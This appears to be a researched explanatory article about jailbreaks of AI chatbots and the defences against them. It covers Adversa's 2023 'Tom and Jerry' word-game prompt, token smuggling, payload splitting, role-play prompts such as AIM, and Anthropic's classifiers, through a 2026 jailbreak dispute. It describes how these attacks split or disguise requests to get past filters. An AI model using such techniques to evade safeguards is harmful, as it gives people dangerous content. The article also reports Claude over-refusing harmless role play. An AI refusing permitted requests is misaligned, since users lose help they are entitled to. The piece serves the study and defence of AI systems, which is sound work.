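# The 2023 "Tom and Jerry" jailbreak of GPT-4 and the later bounties on universal jailbreaks

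## What was the "Tom and Jerry" jailbreak, and who made it?

The "Tom and Jerry" jailbreak is a prompt, a piece of text typed into a chatbot, in which two characters called Tom and Jerry tell a story by adding one word each in turn. The forbidden subject of the story sits in two halves, one for each character, and the chatbot ends up writing out an answer that it would refuse to give if a user asked for it directly. Adversa AI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, published the prompt on 13 April 2023 in a post titled *Universal LLM Jailbreak*, with hot-wiring a car as the main example. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and its rivals.)

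### Training, filters and jailbreaks

Like other language models, GPT-4, which OpenAI put into the paid version of ChatGPT in March 2023, first learned to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from a very large body of text, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI then trained it further to make its answers more accurate and its behaviour closer to what the company wanted. The part of this later training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests is called safety training. Alex Albert, a computer science student who became the best-known jailbreaker of that spring, gave a simplified account of the process in The Cognitive Revolution's *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, a podcast interview from April 2023. People write sample answers for the model to learn from, other people rank its attempts, and the rankings are used to train a reward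 model that shapes the final version. None of this reliably removes what the model learned earlier, so a jailbreak can still bring it out.

Companies also put defences outside the model. A content filter, or classifier, is a separate AI system that checks a chatbot's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classifies as harmful. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot could see a filter working when an answer began to appear on the screen and then vanished.

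A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer has tried to make it refuse. The term comes from iPhone users, who used it to mean getting around the phone's restrictions to add their own apps (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*).

"Universal" has two meanings in this context. Adversa meant that one prompt worked on OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing and Anthropic's Claude, which is more clearly called a "cross-model jailbreak". In later bounty programmes, where companies pay outsiders to find flaws, a universal jailbreak is one technique that gets a single system to answer many forbidden questions. A prompt can easily be universal in one of these senses and not the other. A narrow jailbreak, by contrast, enables one specific behaviour and little else. Anthropic used this distinction between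 universal and narrow jailbreaks in 2026. According to Willison (2026), it maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model, and it classed a jailbreak that had drawn a response from the US government as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

### Jailbreak Chat and the launch of GPT-4

A public collection of jailbreak prompts already existed when Adversa's post appeared. Albert, then 22 and at the University of Washington, started the website Jailbreak Chat in early 2023 after finding that people on Reddit were posting prompts in no order. He gathered prompts from forums and added his own. Visitors could submit more, try other people's, and vote on how well each one worked, Metz reported. Albert had planned a section for each chatbot, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that he dropped the plan when he realised the same prompts worked on all of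 them with slight changes. This was an early, informal version of what Adversa set out to demonstrate that April.

Votes are a loose measure, and in March Albert added a jailbreak score. He ran each prompt against about 50 questions, ranging from a request for a swear word to requests for the most dangerous material. He then had GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, mark each reply as offensive or not. The score comes close to measuring universality across questions, but crudely, because a joke in bad taste counted as much as instructions for a weapon.

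Academic researchers soon used data from the site. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* takes its 78 test prompts from Jailbreak Chat. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of 1,405 jailbreak prompts from several platforms, treats everything on the site as a jailbreak. The site stopped updating after May 2023.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced that, on its internal evaluations, the model was "82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content" than GPT-3.5. Albert thought the number was far too high and tried every prompt on his site against GPT-4. In *Report #4* of his newsletter, he counted 7 out of about 70 that still worked well enough to call high-quality, and conceded that OpenAI was "pretty much on the money".

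The two figures agree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. OpenAI compared how often two models answered forbidden requests. Albert counted how many old prompts still worked on the new model, by his own standard. Most could still produce curse words and slightly offensive jokes, but they failed on requests such as how to build a weapon. His sample also probably made GPT-4 look more resistant than it was, since the prompts dated from before its release and Albert said he knew that OpenAI looked at his site and used ideas from it in further training. A model can resist a public list of old prompts and still be jailbroken by a new one, as GPT-4 was within hours of the newsletter going out.

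### Albert's jailbreak of 16 March

That issue of the newsletter was titled "GPT-4 has ruined jailbreaks". A few hours after sending it, on 16 March, Albert announced on Twitter that he had helped create a jailbreak that got around GPT-4's content filters "every time". His example was a set of instructions for hacking someone's computer. He credited the idea to Vaibhav Kumar and said he himself had "just generalized it". A week later, Albert (2023) told his subscribers in *Report #5* that the tweet had drawn over 1.4 million views.

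Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech, explained the idea in Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*. A model that refuses a direct request for hate speech is also trained to follow instructions and be helpful. Kumar hid the request behind some code and asked for help with the code. While working out a sample output, the model wrote the forbidden text.

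Kumar's earlier jailbreak of Bing worked for one very specific prompt. Albert had also come across a paper on payload splitting, which means dividing a forbidden request into parts that look harmless separately. The theory was that a filter looking for a dangerous phrase would miss the parts. With Kumar's agreement, Albert combined the two ideas. He told VentureBeat that this took him about a day, and that the hard part after the initial concept was making the prompt work for all types of questions. So he wanted a prompt that was universal across questions, on one model. He and Kumar called their version "token smuggling".

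"Every time" is a strong claim, and the tweet gave no count of trials. Albert said that he posted only prompts that had produced answers to the worst of his test questions, but in April he had still not run his 50-question scoring on GPT-4. He had also noticed that GPT-4's jailbroken answers tended to be less detailed than the examples OpenAI had published from an early version. A different prompt, AIM, which Albert added to the site on 18 March, was measured, and it was very effective but did not work every time. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 gave direct answers to 78% of a set of sensitive questions with AIM in March, against 21% without it. By June, the figure with AIM had fallen to 31%.

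### The argument over publishing

When some people who saw the tweets asked Albert why he was doing this, he gave three reasons in *Report #5*. First, he thought that a thousand people writing jailbreaks would find many more kinds of attack than ten researchers in a lab, and that it was better to find them now than five years later in a much stronger model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made a similar point in public. Second, he wanted to expose the choices a company makes when it trains a model to refuse, by showing what the model was like underneath. He told Vice that he was worried about future models whose values companies would decide in private, not about GPT-4's "terrible instructions" for hacking. Third, he wanted to interest people outside AI circles, who would sooner look at a misbehaving chatbot than read a technical forum.

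Adversa said it published its own prompt for a more limited reason, to get the attention of the companies that make chatbots and, "more importantly", of the businesses adopting them on trust. Adversa sells security testing to such businesses, and its post ends with an invitation to get in touch, so it also had a commercial interest in raising the alarm.

In Freethink's *How ChatGPT "jailbreakers" are turning off the AI's safety switch*, Heather Frase, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued against publishing jailbreaks immediately. She had been a red-teamer on GPT-4, attacking the model with OpenAI's permission to find its weaknesses before release. Frase said that a jailbreak nobody shares helps nobody, but that jailbreakers should go to the company first and to the public only if the company does nothing. Otherwise, she argued, bad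 actors may exploit the flaw before anyone can fix it.

According to Freethink, Albert replied that he and Kumar had shared their jailbreaks with OpenAI first and posted them only after weeks with no response. In his own newsletter, Albert wrote only that Kumar had tried to contact OpenAI about token smuggling weeks earlier, and that the company was aware of many of these vulnerabilities anyway. The newsletter version fits the dates better. GPT-4 had been public for two days when Albert posted, and his general prompt had taken about a day to make, so whatever Kumar tried to report weeks earlier must have been an earlier form of his idea. OpenAI may well have known about the technique, but it could hardly have had time to block this prompt before it spread on Twitter.

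The rest of Albert's answer, about how much harm a jailbreak could do, was more convincing, at least for 2023. He wrote that a flaw exposing users' private data should be reported to OpenAI in confidence, but he considered prompts like his less serious because a dedicated person could find much of the same information online. Frase's own tests also suggest that the harm was limited. She got GPT-4 to produce material that might help an aspiring money launderer, but concluded that the launderer would do better to get help from a human. OpenAI left jailbreaks out of the bug bounty it announced that April, and Albert took this as a sign that the company was not very worried either.

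But this argument was about the models of a single year, as Albert acknowledged. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he was in the "sunlight's the best disinfectant" camp for now, that he would probably have to show more discretion later, and that GPT-5 "could be a whole different ballgame". Once a chatbot can supply something dangerous that its user couldn't easily find elsewhere, Frase's order of events looks much harder to dispute.

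Some later jailbreakers have reported their findings through official channels. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a notice on jailbreaks that worked across several models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. It rated them as low in severity on their own but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get weapons instructions or malware. It also noted that various vendors had changed their services to stop them.

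### Two prompts, two Alexes

Albert's prompt and Adversa's are easy to confuse because they came out exactly four weeks apart, both split up a forbidden request, and each is associated with someone named Alex (Alex Albert and Adversa's co-founder, Alex Polyakov).

| | "Tom and Jerry" | Token smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Adversa AI | Alex Albert, from an idea of Vaibhav Kumar's |
| Date | 13 April 2023 | 16 March 2023 |
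| Target | GPT-4, Bard, Bing and Claude | GPT-4 in ChatGPT |
| Form | A story that two characters tell one word at a time | A piece of code whose output the model has to predict |
| Claim | One prompt works across chatbots | Gets around GPT-4's filters "every time" |

Adversa treated Albert's prompt as someone else's work. On 20 March, in *AI Red Teaming LLM for Safe and Secure AI*, it listed the past week's GPT-4 jailbreaks, including token smuggling, with a link to Albert's tweet. The list also includes a separate trick from Reddit in which two characters discuss a forbidden subject. Three and a half weeks later, Adversa published a prompt that combines a two-character dialogue with a split request. The March prompts, including Albert's, probably had some influence on it. However, Adversa's April post names neither Albert nor Kumar, and credits the splitting to old hacking techniques that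 people had used against content moderation decades before. PC Gamer's *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot* credited "Tom and Jerry" to Adversa's researchers.

There is also a small dispute over who was first. Albert called his prompt the first GPT-4 jailbreak to get around the filters every time. Adversa says it published the first GPT-4 jailbreak of any kind, two hours after the model's release. The company named that prompt "RabbitHole" and dates it to 14 March, two days before Albert's tweet.

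Adversa AI's *About us* now lists Polyakov as chief technology officer, while an older item on the company's site, *Success Pitchers*, lists him as chief executive. Albert went to work for Anthropic, whose chatbot was one of the four that Adversa had jailbroken. An issue of his newsletter from 30 June 2023 is titled "Anthropic's first prompt engineer", and his own page lists his job there as head of developer relations. By May 2026, when he appeared in the Behind the Craft podcast episode *Inside How Anthropic Is Building the Next Claude* (2026), he was a research product manager working on the company's next model.

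## Why did splitting a request between two speakers work, and how universal was it?

According to its post, Adversa AI developed the word game in three steps. It started with a dialogue between two characters, because dialogues had worked in other jailbreaks. This went fairly well, but Adversa wrote that content filters stopped the model from starting an answer if the request contained a suspicious keyword. So it split the topic between the characters and had them speak one word at a time. That got past the filter, but the conversations often drifted off topic. Finally, Adversa turned the dialogue into a game that produced a story, and steered the story back to the topic.

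Splitting the topic between two speakers was the only part of the jailbreak with a clearly stated target, the keyword filter. The game and the story gave the model a pretext for answering, since it appeared to be writing fiction rather than advising a thief. Adversa gave no separate reason for having the model produce the answer one word at a time. The most likely reason is that this kept the two halves of the topic apart in the answer as well as in the request.

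Breaking up the answer may have mattered more than Adversa realised. In *MasterKey*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) timed refusals to work out where Bard and Bing did their filtering. A chatbot takes longer to write a longer answer, so the researchers asked a harmless question followed by a forbidden one. A filter on the request would have stopped the chatbot at once, but the refusals took about as long as a full answer. When the forbidden question came first, the refusals arrived much sooner. The researchers concluded that both chatbots checked their answers while writing them, partly by looking for keywords, and did not check requests. If Bard and Bing already worked that way in April, disguising the request did nothing against their filters, and any help must have come from breaking up the answer.

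### A filter that guards a surprise party

Splitting a request can get it past a filter. Suppose an office chatbot must not let Priya find out about her surprise party, and its only protection is a filter that blocks any text containing the phrase "surprise party". If Priya asks about a surprise party, the filter blocks her question. If she supplies "surprise" and "party" as two topics, and the filter checks them separately, both pass. Both should pass, because blocking either word alone would also stop many innocent questions, such as those about surprise inspections or political parties. Blocking innocent questions is called over-refusal.

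Now two characters give the answer in alternating turns, one adding "surprise" and the other "party". A filter that checks only the newest word allows both. A checker that strips out the characters' names and rereads all the text so far allows "surprise" but blocks the answer when the text becomes "surprise party".

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) makes the same point about payload splitting in general. Splitting hides the harm in the input, but the model still has to write the forbidden output, so checking the output could greatly limit the attack. The checker would need to do more than match phrases, because it would also have to catch a character who mentions that everyone will be hiding in the kitchen at six with a cake. Checking each answer separately wouldn't help if Priya asked one day whether anyone had booked the kitchen and another day about cake orders, then put the answers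 together herself. The paper calls this a decomposition attack and distinguishes it from a jailbreak, because the model never has to produce anything forbidden.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) lists "fragmentation concatenation attack" as another name for payload splitting, and credits the technique to a 2023 paper by Daniel Kang and colleagues, who borrowed it from computer security. The technique has also spread beyond chat. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) describes a version that puts the fragments into images. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes job applicants splitting an instruction across a CV so that an AI screening tool assembles it and recommends them. Researchers still use an automated form as a test attack, as in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026).

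### Why the model itself went along

A prompt that gets past a filter doesn't work if the model still refuses it. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training can fail to make a model refuse.

One explanation, which the researchers called competing objectives, is that a jailbreak can set a chatbot's training to refuse against its training to predict likely text and follow instructions. One of their attacks told the model to begin its answer with a phrase of eager agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. Text that begins with such a phrase is very unlikely to continue with a refusal. This attack got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 22% of the test requests. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, the figure dropped to 6%, so the agreement seems to have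 made the difference.

The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so the model can be competent in a format in which it hasn't been taught to refuse. For instance, GPT-4 and Claude could read Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, and they answered some requests in Base64 that they refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues put payload splitting in this category.

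The word game fits both explanations. Its rules are harmless instructions, and each new word naturally continues a story already under way, so a refusal halfway through would go against two of the model's three aims. Safety training also probably included many direct questions about crime but few dialogues in which two characters each supply half of the subject. Both points are inferred from related attacks, because Wei and colleagues cite Adversa's post but report no results for the word game.

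Mismatched generalisation also means that a more capable model can be easier to trick. Wei and colleagues found that their automated payload splitting did not work on GPT-3.5, apparently because the model couldn't follow such complicated inputs. GPT-4 was vulnerable because it could follow them.

### Tests on the models of spring 2023

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4 between 26 April and 1 May 2023 and on Claude v1.3 between 2 and 6 May. They used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming, and labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic, or unclear. Four of the methods were prompts from Jailbreak Chat, the two with the most votes and the two with the highest scores on 13 April, the day Adversa published its own jailbreak.

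| Method | Harmful answers, GPT-4 | Harmful answers, Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3% | 0% |
| AIM, a role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat | 75% | 0% |
| Automated payload splitting | 34% | 59% |
| Strongest combination of techniques on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks works | 100% | 100% |

Splitting alone was moderately effective. On GPT-4, another 28% of the replies were unclear, which suggests that the model often failed to identify the request. The most successful attacks combined several simple techniques, as did the word game. To check whether the results held beyond the original 32 requests, the researchers ran the three best attacks on 317 new ones that GPT-4 and Claude both refused when asked directly. The strongest combination still worked on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

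These models are more than three years old, but the difference between the two columns matters for any claim of universality. AIM worked on three-quarters of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude, while splitting worked better on Claude than on GPT-4. Anthropic had apparently gone too far in training Claude to refuse harmful role play. Under the role-play prompts, Claude refused even to name the mythical horse with a horn.

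### One prompt, four chatbots

Adversa reported that the prompt worked on four chatbots. It said the prompt worked "perfectly" on GPT-4 and without any changes on Bard. Claude was the hardest to break and had resisted many earlier attempts that easily got past ChatGPT's restrictions, but the word game worked on it too. Bing explained hot-wiring only after a request for more detail, but Adversa then found that it would do so without any jailbreak, so its answer isn't evidence that the prompt works.

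Adversa then switched to a question about making an illegal drug. Bing refused it when asked directly but answered it inside the word game, which makes Bing the best-documented success of the four. Adversa described no such comparison for the other three. Wei and colleagues supply part of it for GPT-4 and Claude, because their 32 requests include both hot-wiring a car and making the same drug. Asked directly, Claude v1.3 refused all 32 and GPT-4 answered only one. But Anthropic announced Claude v1.3 on 18 April, five days after Adversa's post, as a version "less susceptible to adversarial attacks". Adversa presumably broke an older Claude, and nobody has shown that the word game worked on v1.3.

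More importantly, Adversa gave neither a success rate nor a number of attempts. A prompt that works one time in ten has a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in seven tries. The demonstration therefore supports only the modest claim that one prompt could get at least one forbidden answer out of each of four companies' chatbots. Adversa called the prompt a proof of concept and "not perfect".

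Jailbreaks that worked across models were possible in 2023 but unusual, and a prompt that worked on ChatGPT would usually fail elsewhere. Deng and colleagues took 85 published jailbreak prompts, replaced names like "ChatGPT" with the name of each chatbot they tested, and sent 68,000 queries. The prompts succeeded 21.12% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 7.13% on GPT-4, but only 0.40% on Bard and 0.63% on Bing. No prompt worked consistently on Bard or Bing. The researchers then trained a language model to write new jailbreaks, which succeeded on about 14% of queries to each of those two chatbots.

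Such jailbreaks still turn up. According to IBTimes UK's *Adversarial Poetry*, researchers from DEXAI, Sapienza University of Rome and the Sant'Anna School announced in November 2025 that requests written as short poems got past the safeguards of nearly every major chatbot in early tests. Mismatched generalisation would predict this, because the poems, like the word game, change the form of a request but keep its content.

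### One prompt, many questions

Adversa offered almost no evidence that its prompt was universal across questions. It wrote that users could replace hot-wiring with any other malicious task, but its post covers two topics, and Adversa tried the second only on Bing.

A jailbreak's success on one topic is a poor guide to its success on others. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried their 78 prompts on 40 questions, five times each on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On GPT-4, the prompts succeeded 76% of the time for fraud and 70% for illegal activities, but only 45% for the category that includes hate and harassment. The paper gives GPT-4's overall success rate as 87.2%, but this seems to be a mistake, because its counts produce that average for GPT-3.5 and about 75% for GPT-4. Both averages are inflated by two political and governmental topics that OpenAI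 did not restrict. Without those topics, GPT-4's average is 66%. This is far above the 7% that Deng and colleagues found a few months later with a similar collection of prompts but different questions. They suspected that companies had added defences in the meantime.

The closest thing to a measurement of the word game itself is a score in *ChatGPT Jailbreak Prompts*, an online list with the same vote and score columns as Jailbreak Chat. The word game appears there as "Universal Jailbreak", marked as working on GPT-4, with a score of 74, against 89 for AIM. The numbers probably come from Albert's site. If so, the score is based on his 50 or so test questions, and the prompt worked on a fair range of them. But the score probably isn't for GPT-4, which Albert had not yet scored that April. A prompt called Evil Confidant has the highest score on the list, 95, yet Wei and colleagues got no harmful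 answers with it on GPT-4. The word game also has −30 votes, tied for the lowest on the list, perhaps because people disliked reading instructions as a dialogue of single words.

### Were the answers any good?

A jailbreak can succeed and still produce a bad answer. Wei and colleagues did not score the accuracy of answers, and Adversa published no check of whether the instructions it got from chatbots would have worked. Such checks are difficult because judging instructions for something dangerous takes an expert.

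In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke them and marked their answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses, counting only the questions it doesn't refuse. A model that normally gets 80% right but gets 60% right when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 25%. Across eight jailbreaks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%.

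More capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using biology questions. Three of the 28 cut the request into fragments. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from coded requests that the weaker models couldn't decode. Accuracy also tended to fall more on questions that needed more reasoning than on those that mainly needed recall.

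The study is limited because it covers only one company's models, uses harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones, and includes many jailbreaks that Anthropic's current classifiers would block. But the trend suggests that the 2023 chatbots gave somewhat worse answers when they played the word game, which would fit Albert's impression that GPT-4's jailbroken answers were short on detail. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on that loss of quality when arguing that a new model is safe to release.

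## How was it patched, and how are jailbreaks patched now?

The best evidence that anyone patched "Tom and Jerry" is a PC Gamer article from the day after the jailbreak was published. The writer tried Adversa's prompt on ChatGPT, Bard and Bing, and it failed on all three. He guessed that the chatbots had "wisened up". PC Gamer's *All content archive* (2023) lists the article under 14 April.

Three companies could have blocked the published wording within a day, but only by moving very fast, and Adversa did not mention warning them in advance. They almost certainly could not have retrained their models in that time. Perhaps nobody had patched anything and the prompt was unreliable. The writer did not report how many times he tried it or whether his ChatGPT was running GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5, and he did not try Claude.

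Whatever stopped the word game did not stop all jailbreaks. The same writer tried another on ChatGPT, asking it to finish a story about a villain's plan, and this partly worked. The chatbot briefly explained how to start making illegal drugs, which it had refused to discuss when he asked directly. He thought a web search would have told him more.

Token smuggling also kept working for a while. Kumar told Tech Monitor that he tried it on GPT-4 as soon as the model came out and that it "worked again", though the output was a little less vicious, which he found encouraging. But the milder output may have come from GPT-4's safety training in general and not from a fix for his technique, since he was comparing a new model with an old one. The fall in AIM's success on GPT-4 that spring is better evidence of patching because it concerns one prompt on one company's model. Even after that fall, AIM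 still worked almost a third of the time, and anyone could copy it from a public website.

None of the four companies appears to have announced a fix for "Tom and Jerry", and it is not publicly known whether or how they blocked the word game. Google said only that it was "carefully addressing" jailbreaks. A few days before Adversa's post, OpenAI had told Metz that it learned from the ways people used its models, and that it might warn, suspend or ban users who kept trying to break its rules.

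### Blocking a prompt and blocking a technique

In general, a developer can patch a jailbreak by changing the model, by filtering what goes into it, or by checking what comes out.

To change the model, the developer trains it to refuse attacks that have worked. Leyla Hujer, the chief technology officer of Preamble, an AI safety company that worked with OpenAI, told Tech Monitor that human testers usually kept inventing tricks until one succeeded, and the attack then went into the training data. Preamble found this tedious and began using one language model to attack another. Adversa AI recommended similar training in its April post, along with "more advanced filtering".

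An input filter is quicker to update because the developer doesn't have to change the model. An output check can catch a harmful answer no matter how the user disguised the request.

All three can fail in the same way, by covering only the examples the developer has seen. For example, the office chatbot has to keep Priya's surprise party secret. If its developer learns about the word game and blocks any prompt containing the names Tom and Jerry, Priya can rename the characters. If the developer then blocks all stories with two narrators, this will annoy people writing innocent stories, and Priya can still try a poem.

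Later in 2023, researchers found strings of characters that jailbroke several chatbots when added to a request. They told OpenAI, Google and other developers before publishing, and many of the strings stopped working, according to Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT*. But the researchers had a program that could produce more, in a supply they described as "virtually unlimited".

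The computer scientist Bo Li said in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* that "it's never possible to patch every hole." Patches also change what attackers do next, and Shawn Shan, a University of Chicago PhD student who studies ways to trick AI models, said in Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots* that a developer can't really predict how.

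### How Constitutional Classifiers work

A more ambitious patch would recognise a forbidden subject in forms the developer has never seen. Anthropic announced an attempt at this in February 2025, in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The system puts trained classifiers around Claude and leaves the model itself unchanged.

Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. For instance, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. They must cover harmless subjects as well as harmful ones, because otherwise the classifiers would block too many harmless requests.

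A language model then writes a large number of harmful and harmless questions and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains that this model can't be one trained to refuse, or it would decline to write the harmful ones. The researchers vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also give a model descriptions of existing attacks and have it invent new ones.

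Finally, Anthropic uses these examples to train two classifiers, adding harmless questions so that the classifiers learn what normal use looks like. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

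The output classifier should work much better against the word game than a keyword filter would, because it judges the whole text so far. When attackers find a new jailbreak, Anthropic can revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

### The automated test

To test the system, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks and some designed to get around classifiers. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

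The 86% is not the chance that an ordinary jailbreak would have worked on Claude. Sharma and colleagues had discarded any prompts that failed even on a model without safety training, and they counted an answer as harmful if it covered as little as a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer. All the attacks concerned ten questions about chemical weapons. More importantly, the classifiers still blocked over 95% of attacks built from techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training examples, much better than a filter that had only learned old wordings would have done.

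The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Developers can fairly easily build a safeguard that blocks most attacks if it can also block almost half of everything else, so the share of attacks blocked means little without the refusal rate.

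Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers of defence on a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the prototype. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training, which had provided most of the protection in 2023, reduced this only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure was probably so low because many attackers had toned down their questions to get past the classifiers.

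### Splitting again, and the 2026 version

Payload splitting was one of the new system's main weaknesses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could still scatter a harmful request through harmless material and have the model reassemble it. They called this a reconstruction attack.

Attackers could also get the model to disguise its answer. Suppose Priya's chatbot calls the party "the audit". A classifier that checks only the answer won't flag a message about who is bringing cake to the audit. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* traces part of the problem to using separate classifiers for the question and the answer, because an attack could depend on the connection between the two.

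These attacks made the model less accurate, as jailbreaks often do. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of very hard science questions, and its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap worried them because it suggested that attackers could find others that reduced accuracy even less.

The researchers replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. Attackers found serious flaws less than half as often per attempt, but the new classifier took 50% more compute to run than the pair. They then put a check that uses less compute in front of it. This first check can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone, because it only flags suspicious conversations for a closer look.

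In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes internally while it writes. Claude computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It also tends to make different mistakes from the exchange classifier, so the system combines their scores before it blocks anything.

Anthropic tried the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Anthropic estimated that the system added roughly 1% to the computing needed. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak for this version.

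The fall in cost is clearer than the fall in refusals. Anthropic called the new refusal rate of 0.05% an 87% drop from the original system, but that figure uses as its baseline the 0.38 percentage points measured earlier on a small sample. On real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues found that their version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Two of their intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

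OpenAI has also screened conversations in stages. Cunningham and colleagues noted that it used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and ran a more compute-intensive check only on those.

### Fable 5, June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic had to patch a jailbreak while the US government was restricting the model. The company had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, to defend their software.

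Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026), their report reached the Trump administration, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the problem with the White House by phone.

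On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The controls would have applied to Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The administration's stated concern was that hostile actors could threaten national security by jailbreaking the models and bypassing the safeguards against malicious use, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. This concern was reasonable in principle, because Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from that ability.

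Anthropic argued that this jailbreak had not exposed it. The company found that several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had first called the jailbreak potentially narrow, but now classed it as "minor", a step below a narrow jailbreak that unlocks something harmful.

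The classification depends on how Anthropic sets its classifiers. Anthropic deliberately has them block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and it had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any previous model. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had got past the classifiers only on requests within this margin. A jailbreak can therefore get the model to do something the classifiers should have blocked and still give an attacker almost nothing new.

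Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former Microsoft security expert, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She found the bypass simple but did not think Anthropic should try to close it. She wrote that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Defenders need a model that can find weaknesses in software so they can repair them, and attackers can use the same findings.

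About 100 cybersecurity professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at such work and that defenders were losing a useful tool. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and it had chosen Moussouris as a reviewer. But others could easily check the claim about weaker models, and the signatories included people from Google and Nvidia.

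The dispute was partly political. Kahn cited an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris had angered White House officials, who considered her a "radical Democrat". Willison quoted another passage from Axios, which said one way to end the standoff might be for Anthropic to make its models impossible to jailbreak, but added that this might not be achievable.

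The government accepted less than that. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

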